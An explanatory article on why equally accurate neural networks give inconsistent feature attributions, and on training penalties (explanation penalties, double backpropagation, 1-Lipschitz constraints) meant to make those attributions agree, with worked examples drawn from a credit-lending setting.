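# Training neural networks so that equally accurate models give consistent feature attributions

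## Why equally accurate networks give different attributions

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that the outputs match a set of labelled examples. People can't read the reason for a single output from the weights, so those who need one, such as a lender who has to justify a refusal, usually compute a *feature attribution*, a set of scores meant to show how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Training the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, often produces two networks that are about equally accurate but whose attributions give the highest scores to different features for the same prediction.

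Several families of training methods try to reduce the disagreement between equally accurate networks' attributions. Judging these methods requires knowing which attributions should agree, how to measure the disagreement, and how large it is in networks not trained to reduce it.

### Many models, one accuracy

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many models that fit the same data equally well but imply different accounts of it. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.) The corresponding formal object is the *Rashomon set*: all models in a given class whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best model's loss. If F is the class of models, L(f) the loss of model f, and L* the lowest loss in the class, then

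R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. If the loss is the error rate and the best network classifies 90% of cases correctly, ε = 0.01 admits every network that is at least 89% accurate.

Nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, because the weights vary continuously. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of training a pool of networks and keeping those within ε of the best one in the pool. This gives a sample of the near-optimal networks that one training procedure reaches, and the sample is probably narrow.

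Many networks can be equally accurate when features are correlated. Suppose a bank trains two networks, A and B, to predict default from five features: savings, loan duration, credit history, loan amount and age. In the bank's records, most applicants with high savings also have good credit histories. A network can therefore shift weight from savings to credit history with little loss of accuracy, and the random initialization may determine which of the two it relies on more. A and B may therefore weight these features differently even though both refuse the same applicant.

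### How attribution methods score features

The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input feature. It measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed.

*Integrated gradients* looks further than the immediate neighbourhood. It takes a baseline input x′, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, averages the input gradient along the way, and multiplies by the change in each feature:

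IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a version that defines v(S) as the network's average output when the features in subset S keep the applicant's values and the other features take their values from rows of a background dataset. The SHAP value of feature i is the average change in v when i is added to a subset, weighted according to the subset's size. Computing this exactly requires 2^(d−1) subsets for each of d features, so practical versions sample the subsets as well as the background rows.

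LIME also works by sampling. It generates perturbed copies of the input, records the network's output on each, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

Attribution methods can disagree about a single network even when each is computed correctly. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The input gradient is (3, 2), which ranks x₁ above x₂. Integrated gradients gives (3, 3), and so does SHAP when the only background row is the baseline. The input gradient describes the effect of small changes around the point, whereas the other two methods divide the total change in f from the baseline between the inputs.

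### What can agree with what

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) sorts comparisons of explanations by whether the network, the input or the attribution method stays fixed. In the bank example, the refused applicant is the fixed input.

*Cross-network consistency* is how similar the attributions of equally accurate networks are for the same input and method. It is low if the input gradient ranks savings first for network A but credit history first for network B. *Explainer agreement* is how similar the attributions of different methods are for the same network and input. It is low if, for network A, the input gradient ranks savings first but SHAP ranks loan duration first.

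An attribution can also be compared with a person's judgment or with the network's own behavior. *Plausibility* is how well an attribution matches the evidence a person marked as relevant. If a loan officer marked credit history, for example, B's attribution is the more plausible one. *Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how well an attribution reflects what the network's prediction depends on. If A's attribution ranks savings first, but A's output hardly changes when someone replaces the applicant's savings with other realistic values, the attribution is unfaithful, even if the loan officer finds it sensible.

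A high score on one of these does not guarantee a high score on the others. For example, a method that ranked savings first for every network and every applicant would have perfect cross-network consistency but virtually no faithfulness.

Papers in this field often describe two networks with different attributions as having different "mechanisms", a word that can mean two things. One is *reliance*, or how much a network's output depends on a feature, which researchers can show by changing or removing the feature. The other is *internal computation*, the steps inside the network that produce the output. A network that computes 2 × (savings − loan amount) and one that computes 2 × savings − 2 × loan amount take different steps but give the same output for every input. The two networks have the same reliance on each feature and the same input gradients, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values,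 because all of these depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. Such attributions can therefore provide evidence about reliance, but they cannot distinguish between two internal computations of the same function.

### Putting a number on agreement

Two measures appear in most of the experiments. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) compares the whole ordering and runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the two bank networks give these attributions for the refused applicant:

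| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Loan duration | 0.30 | 2 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Credit history | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Loan amount | 0.06 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Age | 0.04 | 5 | 0.12 | 3 |

The top three features of A are savings, duration and credit history; those of B are credit history, duration and age. They share two, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3, or about 0.67. For the rank correlation, take the difference in rank for each feature (−3, 0, 2, −1, 2), square the differences and add them up, which gives 18. With n = 5 features,

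ρ = 1 − 6 × 18 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10.

So the same pair of attributions can look fairly similar or almost unrelated, depending on the measure. An overlap figure also means little without a baseline for chance. For example, two random choices of three features out of five share 60% of their members on average, so an overlap of 0.67 is hardly evidence of agreement.

Müller and colleagues found that top-k disagreement and the Euclidean distance between raw attribution scores mostly gave quite different results for the same set of networks. Which measure showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the attribution method.

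### How large the disagreement is

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) made early measurements of how much attributions differ between networks in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, which mainly proposes a remedy based on voting among networks. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in the random seed for the initial weights, and another 500 that differed only in which single example was missing from the training data. They drew 24 networks at random and compared the input gradients of all 276 pairs on each test input. As a baseline, they compared one network's gradients on different inputs, which have no particular reason to match.

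| Dataset | Top-5 overlap, different seeds | Rank correlation, different seeds | Top-5 overlap, one example removed | Baseline: top-5 overlap of different inputs, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

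The baseline column compares networks trained with different seeds. On German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, two such networks shared on average about 1.35 of their five top features (0.27 × 5). Two networks' top features for the same applicant overlapped only slightly more than one network's top features for two different applicants. On Seizure, they overlapped slightly less. The overlap was much higher on the other three datasets, so "fewer than two of five" describes only German Credit and Seizure. On German Credit, it holds only when the seeds differ. When the networks differed only by a single training example, the overlap rose to nearly half. On Seizure, that overlap was only a quarter, which is still fewer than two features of five.

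Some of the disagreement in attributions in the German Credit figure may occur where the networks also predict different labels. At least one pair of networks predicted different labels on 57% of the German Credit test inputs, and the paper does not say that it restricts the comparison to inputs on which the two networks predict the same label.

In 2023, Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection of news texts, varying only the initial weights, and kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy. They compared two networks' attributions only where both predicted the same label, and the networks' output probabilities were almost indistinguishable. Even so, in nearly all combinations of dataset and attribution method, disagreement over the top-k features was high and varied widely between pairs of networks. They also compared the attribution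 methods with each other. No pair of methods disagreed most across all datasets and measures, and networks trained on the same data often differed in which methods agreed.

### Which part of training causes it

Training is random at several points, and the study by Apicella and colleagues separates three of them: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step to prevent overfitting. For each of five datasets and four batch sizes, they trained four pools of 100 networks. In each of the first three pools, one source of randomness varied while the other two stayed fixed. In the fourth, all three varied, as in ordinary training. They used small fully connected networks for the three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for the two image datasets. They then measured top-k overlap at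 ten tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03, using input gradients, integrated gradients and two other attribution methods, again only where the two networks predicted the same class.

On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally produced the lowest overlap between attributions. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout had more similar attributions. When everything varied, the overlap was about the same as when only the initial weights did. On images, the differences between the sources were small. Because the tabular and image experiments used different architectures, this contrast could be due to the data, the architecture, or both.

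Surprisingly, smaller Rashomon sets (sets of near-optimal networks) often showed more disagreement between attributions on the tabular data. Varying the initial weights left fewer networks within a given accuracy tolerance, and their attributions differed more. On images, the overlap between attributions stayed nearly flat as the tolerance ε changed, so a stricter accuracy requirement did not select networks with more similar attributions.

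### When the predictions agree but the type of model differs

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, varies the type of model instead of the seed. The main experiment covers 24 tabular datasets and five models: four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, which is linear. It compares SHAP values for every pair of models, using only the test inputs for which all five predict the same label (68.3% on average). The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

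Part of this gap reflects a real difference in what the models can represent. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, whatever values the other features take. A tree can make the effect of savings depend on the size of the loan, and its SHAP values then reflect that dependence. On the Adult income dataset, among people for whom both models made the same prediction, sex was consistently one of the top three features for logistic regression, while marital status was consistently in the top three for a boosted-tree model. A fairness audit that relied on these attributions could flag the logistic regression for its use of sex and pass the boosted-tree model.

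The paper's title overstates its results for neural networks. In a separate comparison, the mean correlation was 0.827 between pairs of linear models and 0.717 between pairs of tree-based models, but only 0.552 between pairs of neural networks, with 34.4% of comparisons below 0.5. That is barely above the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based or linear model. Keeping the model class fixed therefore increases agreement only slightly for neural networks, and the author concedes that the theory does not cover this. The correlation of 1.000 between boosted-tree models with different seeds may also be misleading, because XGBoost, the library used, draws no random subsamples by default, so a new seed may just reproduce the same model.

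### Noise from the explainer

Input gradients are deterministic for a fixed network, and so are integrated gradients for a given baseline and number of steps. Any difference in those scores between two networks comes from the networks. SHAP and LIME use sampling, so their scores can differ between two runs on the same network.

Hwang and colleagues tried to separate the disagreement in SHAP attributions caused by the model from that caused by the explainer. They used one random seed to train the model and another to draw SHAP's background rows, then varied each seed while holding the other fixed. They tested five types of model on four datasets, with five runs per setting and 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. The model generally caused more of the disagreement on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while the explainer caused more on the two large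 ones, which have about 45,000 records each. The split is approximate because the explainer seed does not fully control which subsets of features SHAP samples.

The noise can change even which feature ranks first. With a fixed transformer network, two runs of SHAP gave different top features in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, one of the large datasets. The top features could differ even when the network was confident in its prediction. For one German Credit applicant, whom the network rated a bad risk with probability 0.94, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

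SHAP's top features differ less between runs when it uses more computation. Going from 100 to 1,600 background rows on Give Me Some Credit cut the share of run pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, the disagreement fell to roughly zero once SHAP used all the training rows, because with eight features it could also go through every feature subset. It could not do this with the sixteen features of German Credit, where the neural networks' top three still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of comparisons under most sampling schemes. People use less computation because the runs are slow, with one configuration on the 9,000 test inputs of Give Me Some Credit taking about 24 hours on a single GPU, even with 100 background rows.

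Summarising the background data by clustering also made the runs agree with each other. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 78 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Changes to training cannot remove this noise, because it comes from sampling around the finished network. A training method might widen the gaps between feature scores so that the noise reorders them less often. Researchers who report that a new training method improves SHAP agreement between networks therefore also need to report how much two SHAP runs on the same network disagree. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement training could have affected.

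### Whether the difference is real

Even after accounting for explainer noise, it is unclear what a difference in attributions means. Black and colleagues take inconsistent attributions to suggest that networks reach their predictions by different processes. Apicella and colleagues make a weaker claim, that low overlap is evidence that the networks associate a prediction with different features but does not prove that their causal mechanisms differ. The weaker claim seems right for input gradients in particular, because Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can predict identical labels everywhere while their gradients differ almost arbitrarily.

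Some differences in attribution do matter. Suppose network A relies on savings and network B on credit history, and in a bank's records, applicants with one always have the other. A and B then make the same predictions on every record the bank can test, and only their attributions differ. If the bank opens in a country where young people have savings but no credit history, A will approve applicants whom B refuses. Comparing the attributions beforehand would have shown that the networks rely on different features, which no accuracy test on the old records could detect.

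A December 2025 study of sequential decisions examined policies, which are trained models that choose one action after another in an environment. Policies that behaved identically in the original environment had different feature attributions, and their behaviour diverged when conditions shifted. Making their attributions match would be an improvement only if their reliance on the features also changed.

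## How a penalty selects one network among many

Ordinary training minimises only the loss, so the random seed largely determines which member of the Rashomon set it reaches. An *explanation penalty* adds a second term to minimise, Ω(f), which grows as the attributions of a network f move away from a stated target, such as small input gradients for every feature or a score of zero for one particular feature. All runs give the same attributions if only one network in the set minimises Ω and training finds it every time, but neither condition is guaranteed.

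### Two forms of the problem

The constrained form looks for the smallest penalty among the networks that are accurate enough:

minimise Ω(f) subject to L(f) ≤ L* + ε.

The penalised form adds the penalty to the loss, with a *penalty weight* λ that sets how much it counts against accuracy:

minimise L(f) + λΩ(f).

The constrained form states the goal directly but is hard to use. Nobody knows L* before training, and *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes computing the Rashomon set as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. The penalised form only adds a term to the ordinary training loss. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, formulate it for any penalty that is a differentiable function of the attributions. One of their penalties grows when neighbouring pixels of an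 image have different scores.

Every solution of the penalised form also solves a constrained problem. Let N be a network that minimises L + λΩ. Any network with a smaller penalty than N must have a higher loss, because otherwise its total would be lower than N's. So N has the smallest penalty of all networks whose loss is at most L(N), and it solves the constrained problem with tolerance ε = L(N) − L*.

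*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that when the loss and the penalty are convex, a solution to the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum of the two for a suitable weight, under mild conditions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

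A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and for non-convex problems some constrained solutions may be impossible to find with any λ. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a single parameter x between 0 and π/2, where the loss is sin x and the penalty is cos x. The lowest loss is 0, at x = 0. A tolerance of ε = 0.5 admits every x up to π/6, and the penalty in that range is smallest at π/6. But sin x + λ cos x never has its minimum there. For λ below 1 the minimum is at x = 0, where the penalty is largest. For λ above 1 it jumps to x = π/2, where the loss is 1, twice the tolerance. Someone trying different values of λ would see either no improvement in the penalty or an unacceptable loss, and could wrongly conclude that no solution exists in between.

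### How large λ can be

A simple bound shows when the penalised solution stays in the Rashomon set. Let M be a network with the lowest loss, L*. Because N minimises the sum, L(N) + λΩ(N) ≤ L* + λΩ(M). If the penalty is never negative, it follows that

L(N) − L* ≤ λΩ(M).

So N is guaranteed to be in the set if λ ≤ ε/Ω(M). For larger λ, N may fall outside it, because the penalty has more influence on training relative to the labels. If the penalty is on the size of all input gradients, the extreme case is a network that gives the same output for every input. Any two such networks have zero gradients, so their gradients agree perfectly, but neither network is useful to a lender.

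Erion and colleagues' 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, shows the trade-off. They tried values of λ from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹ and, among those that kept test accuracy within 10% of the unpenalised network's, chose the one with the smallest penalty. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. If the loss is the error rate, the penalised network is in the Rashomon set for ε = 0.10 but not for ε = 0.01. The penalised network's smoother attributions therefore don't show that an equally accurate network with smooth attributions exists. They also used a stricter cutoff of 1%, at which the networks were still modestly more robust to image noise than the baseline.

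Sweeps like this take many training runs because λ has no meaning on its own. Multiplying the penalty by 100 changes the right λ by the same factor, and a value that works for one architecture may fail for another. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a suitable coefficient for making a network sparse. They recommend an adaptive weight instead. Applied to attributions, the weight on the loss would rise while the loss exceeds L* + ε and fall once the loss drops below that limit. In their test, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, whereas the adaptive method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a coefficient that worked, and none of their experiments involves attributions.

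### Two identical features

For a linear model, we can work out exactly which solution each penalty selects. Suppose that savings (x₁) and credit history (x₂), suitably scaled, are equal for every applicant in the bank's records, and that the correct output is their common value. The model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the records perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input gradient is (w₁, w₂) at every input, so these models have different attributions, and no single ranking of the two features is faithful to all of them.

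Consider three penalties on the gradient:

- With the squared penalty w₁² + w₂², substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ gives ½ + 2(w₁ − ½)², which is smallest at w₁ = 0.5.
- With a penalty on x₂ alone, w₂², the minimum is zero, at (1, 0).
- With the absolute-value penalty |w₁| + |w₂|, every split into non-negative weights costs exactly 1. Splits with a negative weight cost more: (1.5, −0.5), for example, costs 2.

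| Penalty | Weights selected | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| w₂² | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | any non-negative split | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The last column describes an applicant with savings but no credit history, a combination that does not appear in the records. Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 halves the output of the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) and leaves the output of the model with weights (1, 0) unchanged. So the choice of penalty here changes how much the model relies on each feature, as well as the attributions. Both change because the gradient of a linear function determines the effect of any change in its inputs, however large. A nonlinear network could have a zero gradient for x₂ at every training input and still respond when x₂ changes by a larger amount.

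The squared penalty and the penalty on x₂ each make attributions perfectly consistent across networks, but they select different models. The records give no reason to prefer either model, so the choice has to rest on other information. If credit history is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task, then networks trained with the squared penalty will have consistent attributions but will all rely on the shortcut for half of their output.

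The example also shows how a penalty can reduce accuracy. With features scaled to unit variance, the squared-error loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and the squared penalty gives w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), which is too small for an exact fit at any positive λ. A tolerance of ε = 0.01 allows λ up to 2/9 (about 0.22), where the weights are (0.45, 0.45). The constrained form with the same tolerance gives the same weights, as expected for a convex problem. The penalty on x₂ alone is zero at (1, 0), where the loss is also zero, so no λ is too large for that penalty. Whether a large λ can push the loss past the tolerance depends on whether the Rashomon set contains a model that already meets the target.

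### Ties and near-ties

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, state the general version of this result for linear regression. If two features are identical in the data, a strictly convex penalty gives them equal weights for every positive λ. (A penalty is strictly convex if its value at the midpoint of any two different solutions is less than the average of its values at those solutions.) The lemma also requires the penalty to be symmetric in the two weights, a condition missing from its statement. For example, w₁² + 2w₂² is strictly convex but divides a total weight of 1 into 2/3 and 1/3. With the absolute-value penalty (the lasso), any division of the total into weights of the same sign is equally good.

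*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All of the solutions give the same outputs on the data, and no two give the same feature weights of opposite sign, which can happen without a penalty. They can still differ in which features have nonzero weights. In one example with five observations and ten features, two algorithms solved the same lasso problem, and one gave the fourth feature a weight of 0.497 while the other gave it zero.

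Exact ties are rare when the features vary continuously, because the lasso solution is then unique with probability one. They can arise when features are discrete, as many are in lending data. Even a unique solution can be fragile. Zou and Hastie point out that the lasso's weights for two features can stay far apart as the features' correlation approaches 1, whereas adding a squared penalty forces the weights together.

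Networks can also disagree because they stop just short of the minimum. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, show that in linear regression with a squared penalty, the near-optimal weights form an ellipsoid that stretches as features become more correlated. For two features with unit variance, no penalty and a loss within ε = 0.01 of the minimum, w₁ can vary over a range of 0.2 if the features are uncorrelated and about 1.42 if their correlation is 0.99. Adding a squared penalty with weight 0.1 reduces the second range to about 0.44, if ε now applies to the penalised objective. The penalty therefore makes near-optimal models much more similar, but not identical.

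### Why a neural network can still have several solutions

In the linear case, only one of the models that fit the data minimizes the squared penalty. If two different models both had the smallest penalty, the model halfway between them would also fit the data, and its penalty would be even smaller because the squared penalty is strictly convex, which is a contradiction.

The argument fails for neural networks because averaging the weights of two accurate networks need not give an accurate network. For example, an architecture might be able to use either savings or credit history but never a mixture, so that it can reach the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0.5, 0.5). Both solutions have a squared penalty of 1 and the same accuracy, so they tie in the constrained form and, if λ is small enough to keep the model accurate, in the penalised form too. The random seed then determines which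 one training finds, as it did without a penalty, and the two solutions' attributions share no features.

Ties between networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are harmless, because the networks compute the same function and so have the same attributions. Local minima are more serious, because training moves downhill from a random starting point and may stop at a different minimum in each run, even if only one is the best overall. Black and colleagues suggest that inconsistent gradients may come from many local minima with the same loss, each corresponding to a different rationale. An explanation penalty helps to the extent that these minima differ in Ω and training can get from one to another.

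### Identical labels with unrelated gradients

Black and colleagues' theorem on gradients, mentioned earlier, shows how little the labels constrain the attributions. A binary classifier labels each input by the sign of a score h(x). For any other function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first, but whose score has the same gradient as g at every input further than a chosen margin m from the decision boundary.

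The proof builds the new score s(x) in three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into regions in which the first classifier gives a single label.
2. In each positive region, shift g up or down by a constant until it is above zero everywhere: s = g − inf g + c, for a small positive c. In each negative region, shift it until it is below zero everywhere: s = g − sup g − c. Adding a constant does not change a gradient.
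3. The score now jumps at the boundary. To remove the jump, multiply s by d(x)/m wherever the distance d(x) to the boundary is less than m. The score then falls smoothly to zero at the boundary and keeps its sign on either side.

For example, suppose both features range from −1 to 1, the original score is h = x₁, and g = x₂. With c and m both 0.1, the new score s is x₂ + 1.1 where x₁ is positive and x₂ − 1.1 where x₁ is negative, except in a narrow strip around x₁ = 0. The two classifiers give the same label everywhere, but at the input (0.5, 0.3) the gradient of h is (1, 0) and the gradient of s is (0, 1), so h is locally sensitive only to x₁ and s only to x₂.

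This gradient correctly shows that the score changes with x₂, but it is misleading about the label, which no change in x₂ can alter. Whether the network relies on x₂ therefore depends on whether we mean its score or its label. If the bank acts only on the label, a penalty that moved training from s to h would change the attributions substantially without changing any decisions.

Attributions that cover a longer distance may do better. With a baseline of (−0.5, −0.3), the integrated gradients path crosses the boundary, and x₁ scores 2.26 and x₂ scores 0.54, so x₁ ranks first for s as it does for h. With a baseline on the same side of the boundary as the input, the path might never enter the strip.

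The theorem is worded as if one classifier works for every margin, but the construction produces a different classifier for each margin. A network built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, computes a piecewise linear function, so it can usually only approximate s. Most importantly, the theorem proves that such pairs exist but does not prove that training finds them. The evidence that ordinary training produces dissimilar gradients comes from experiments.

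### What attributions can identify

How much two networks' attributions must agree depends on what else the networks share. Networks that give the same label to every input have the same decision boundary. On that boundary, their gradients are both perpendicular to it, provided they exist and are nonzero. Away from the boundary, the gradients can be unrelated, as the theorem shows.

Equal scores on the data are a stronger condition, but they still do not determine the gradients. In the example with identical features, the records determine the effect of raising savings and credit history together, which is w₁ + w₂ = 1, but not the effect of raising one alone. When the data points are separate, they constrain the gradients even less. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values, such as an applicant's number of existing loans. Adding sin(2πx) to a network's output changes nothing at any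 whole number, because the sine is zero there, but it adds 2π, or about 6.3, to the derivative at each one.

Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features, varying only the seed, and kept the most accurate 3%. At some inputs, these networks gave almost the same probability but had gradients in very different directions. They then computed Shapley-value attributions on three credit and insurance datasets. On two of them, the uncertainty arising from differences between the networks' predictions for a person barely predicted how closely the networks' attributions agreed (rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23). On the third, attributions agreed less when this uncertainty was greater (−0.34 to −0.58). Explainer noise cannot account for the differences between networks' attributions, because Brunet and colleagues used the same random samples for every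 network.

Two networks are guaranteed to have matching gradients only if they give the same output for every possible input. Their integrated gradients and exact SHAP values then match too. Erion and colleagues call this property *implementation invariance* and consider it desirable in an attribution method, since the scores do not depend on how the function is built.

The same property hides differences in internal computation, even when one network computes with a feature that the other ignores. For example, one network might output x₁ directly, while another computes x₁ + x₂ in one hidden unit and x₂ in a second, then subtracts the second unit's value from the first's. Their outputs are always equal, and x₂ has an attribution of zero in both. The zero correctly reflects that changing x₂ has no effect on the output, but it doesn't show that the second network computes x₂ and then cancels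 it. Any explanation penalty based on these attributions is also equal for both networks, so minimising it cannot favour one over the other. To study the internal computation, researchers have to examine or alter the hidden units.

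## Penalising input gradients and bounding sensitivity

Some training constraints require the output to change little when the input changes a little, whichever feature is responsible. They are easy to apply because nobody has to decide in advance which features matter, but they do not obviously force two networks to rely on the same features. One approach penalises the input gradient at each training example. Another builds a network whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate anywhere.

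### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun proposed penalising input gradients in 1992 to improve generalisation, and called the procedure *double backpropagation*. In 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez used it to make networks easier to interpret and more robust to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, give the general form of the penalised loss. With the usual squared norm it is

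ℓ(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖²,

where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on one example and ∇ₓℓ is its input gradient.

For example, suppose the bank's model gives an applicant the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (2, 1), where x₁ is savings and x₂ is credit history, both measured relative to the average applicant. The probability of repayment is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One applicant in the records, with x = (0.5, 0), repaid the loan. A training step on this applicant goes as follows:

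1. The forward pass computes s = 1, p = 0.73 and the loss, −ln p = 0.31.
2. The first backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which is −(1 − p)(w₁, w₂) = (−0.54, −0.27).
3. The squared norm of this gradient is 0.36.
4. The second backward pass differentiates the loss plus λ times the squared norm, this time with respect to the weights. With λ = 0.1 the result is (−0.13, 0.014), so the update raises w₁ and lowers w₂.

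The loss alone would leave w₂ unchanged because this applicant's x₂ is zero. The penalty lowers w₂ because w₂ increases the model's sensitivity without improving the prediction.

The last step takes derivatives of derivatives. This works even in ReLU networks, where the second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, because the input gradient still depends on the weights. The second backward pass goes through the operations of both the forward pass and the first backward pass, which by a rough count doubles the computation needed for training. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong et al., AAAI 2023) reports measurements for a related method that needs more computation because it compares the gradients at two nearby inputs. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that method took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training and used 2.65 times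 as much memory.

### Loss, log-probability or score

The penalty can apply to the gradient of the loss, of a log-probability or of the raw score. In the two-class example, all three gradients are multiples of the same vector:

| Quantity differentiated | Gradient for an applicant who repaid | Squared norm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score s | ∇s | 5 |
| Log-probability of the correct label | (1 − p)∇s | 0.36 |
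| Cross-entropy loss | −(1 − p)∇s | 0.36 |

The loss is the negative of the log-probability of the correct label, so penalising the input gradient of either has the same effect. This penalty gives less weight to examples that the network already labels correctly with high probability, so the network can lower it just by becoming more confident. A penalty on the input gradient of the raw score doesn't weight examples this way.

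With three or more classes, the choice also affects which attributions the penalty can control. A network for K classes produces K scores, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same function c(x) to every score therefore leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but adds ∇c to the input gradient of each score. So two networks can have the same probabilities and loss-gradient penalty, while the input gradients of their raw scores rank the features differently. The penalty can't reduce this disagreement, so the reported attributions should be computed from the quantity that the penalty constrains.

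### Small gradients can still point in different directions

Multiplying the weights and any biases in a network's last layer by 0.1 divides every score and every input gradient by ten. The squared gradient norm falls by a factor of 100, but the labels and the ranking of the features stay the same. Suppose networks A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) with respect to savings and credit history. Scaling both by 0.1 reduces the Euclidean distance between them from 1.41 to 0.14, yet savings still ranks first for A and credit history for B.

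Joo and colleagues make this argument about one network's gradients at two nearby inputs. Earlier methods tried to stabilise attributions by penalising the distance between those gradients, or by penalising the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Both penalties fall when the scores shrink, even if the gradients still point in different directions. Joo and colleagues therefore propose a cosine distance, ½(1 − cos), which depends only on direction. To first order, it is at most

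δ‖H‖ / ‖∇g‖,

where δ is the distance between the inputs, H the Hessian and ∇g the gradient of the score. Shrinking the scores reduces the numerator and the denominator equally, so the bound stays the same.

Likewise, if a study compares two networks by the Euclidean distance between their raw gradients, an improvement could come entirely from the gradients shrinking. Rank correlation and top-k overlap avoid this problem because they don't depend on the gradients' overall scale.

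A penalty on gradient size can still change the gradient's direction, but only through its trade-off with accuracy. For a linear score, the penalty on the raw-score gradient is the same squared penalty that produced (0.5, 0.5) in the example with identical features.

### Bounding the slope everywhere

Double backpropagation applies its penalty only at the training inputs. If a feature x takes only whole-number values, adding (1 − cos 2πx)/2 to the output leaves the loss and the penalty unchanged, because the added term and its slope are both zero at every whole number. However, it raises the output by 1 halfway between two whole numbers.

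A *1-Lipschitz* network rules this out. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, define the property as

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for every pair of inputs x and z.

The gradient therefore has a norm of at most 1 wherever it exists, including far from the data. The added cosine term has a maximum slope of π, so it would violate the bound. The simplest way to build a 1-Lipschitz network is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, since a chain of such layers is 1-Lipschitz too. *Spectral normalisation*, for instance, divides a layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

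The bound also guarantees robustness when the sign of f(x) gives the label. If f(x) = 0.3, any change to x with a norm below 0.3 leaves the label the same, because a change that small cannot bring f to zero.

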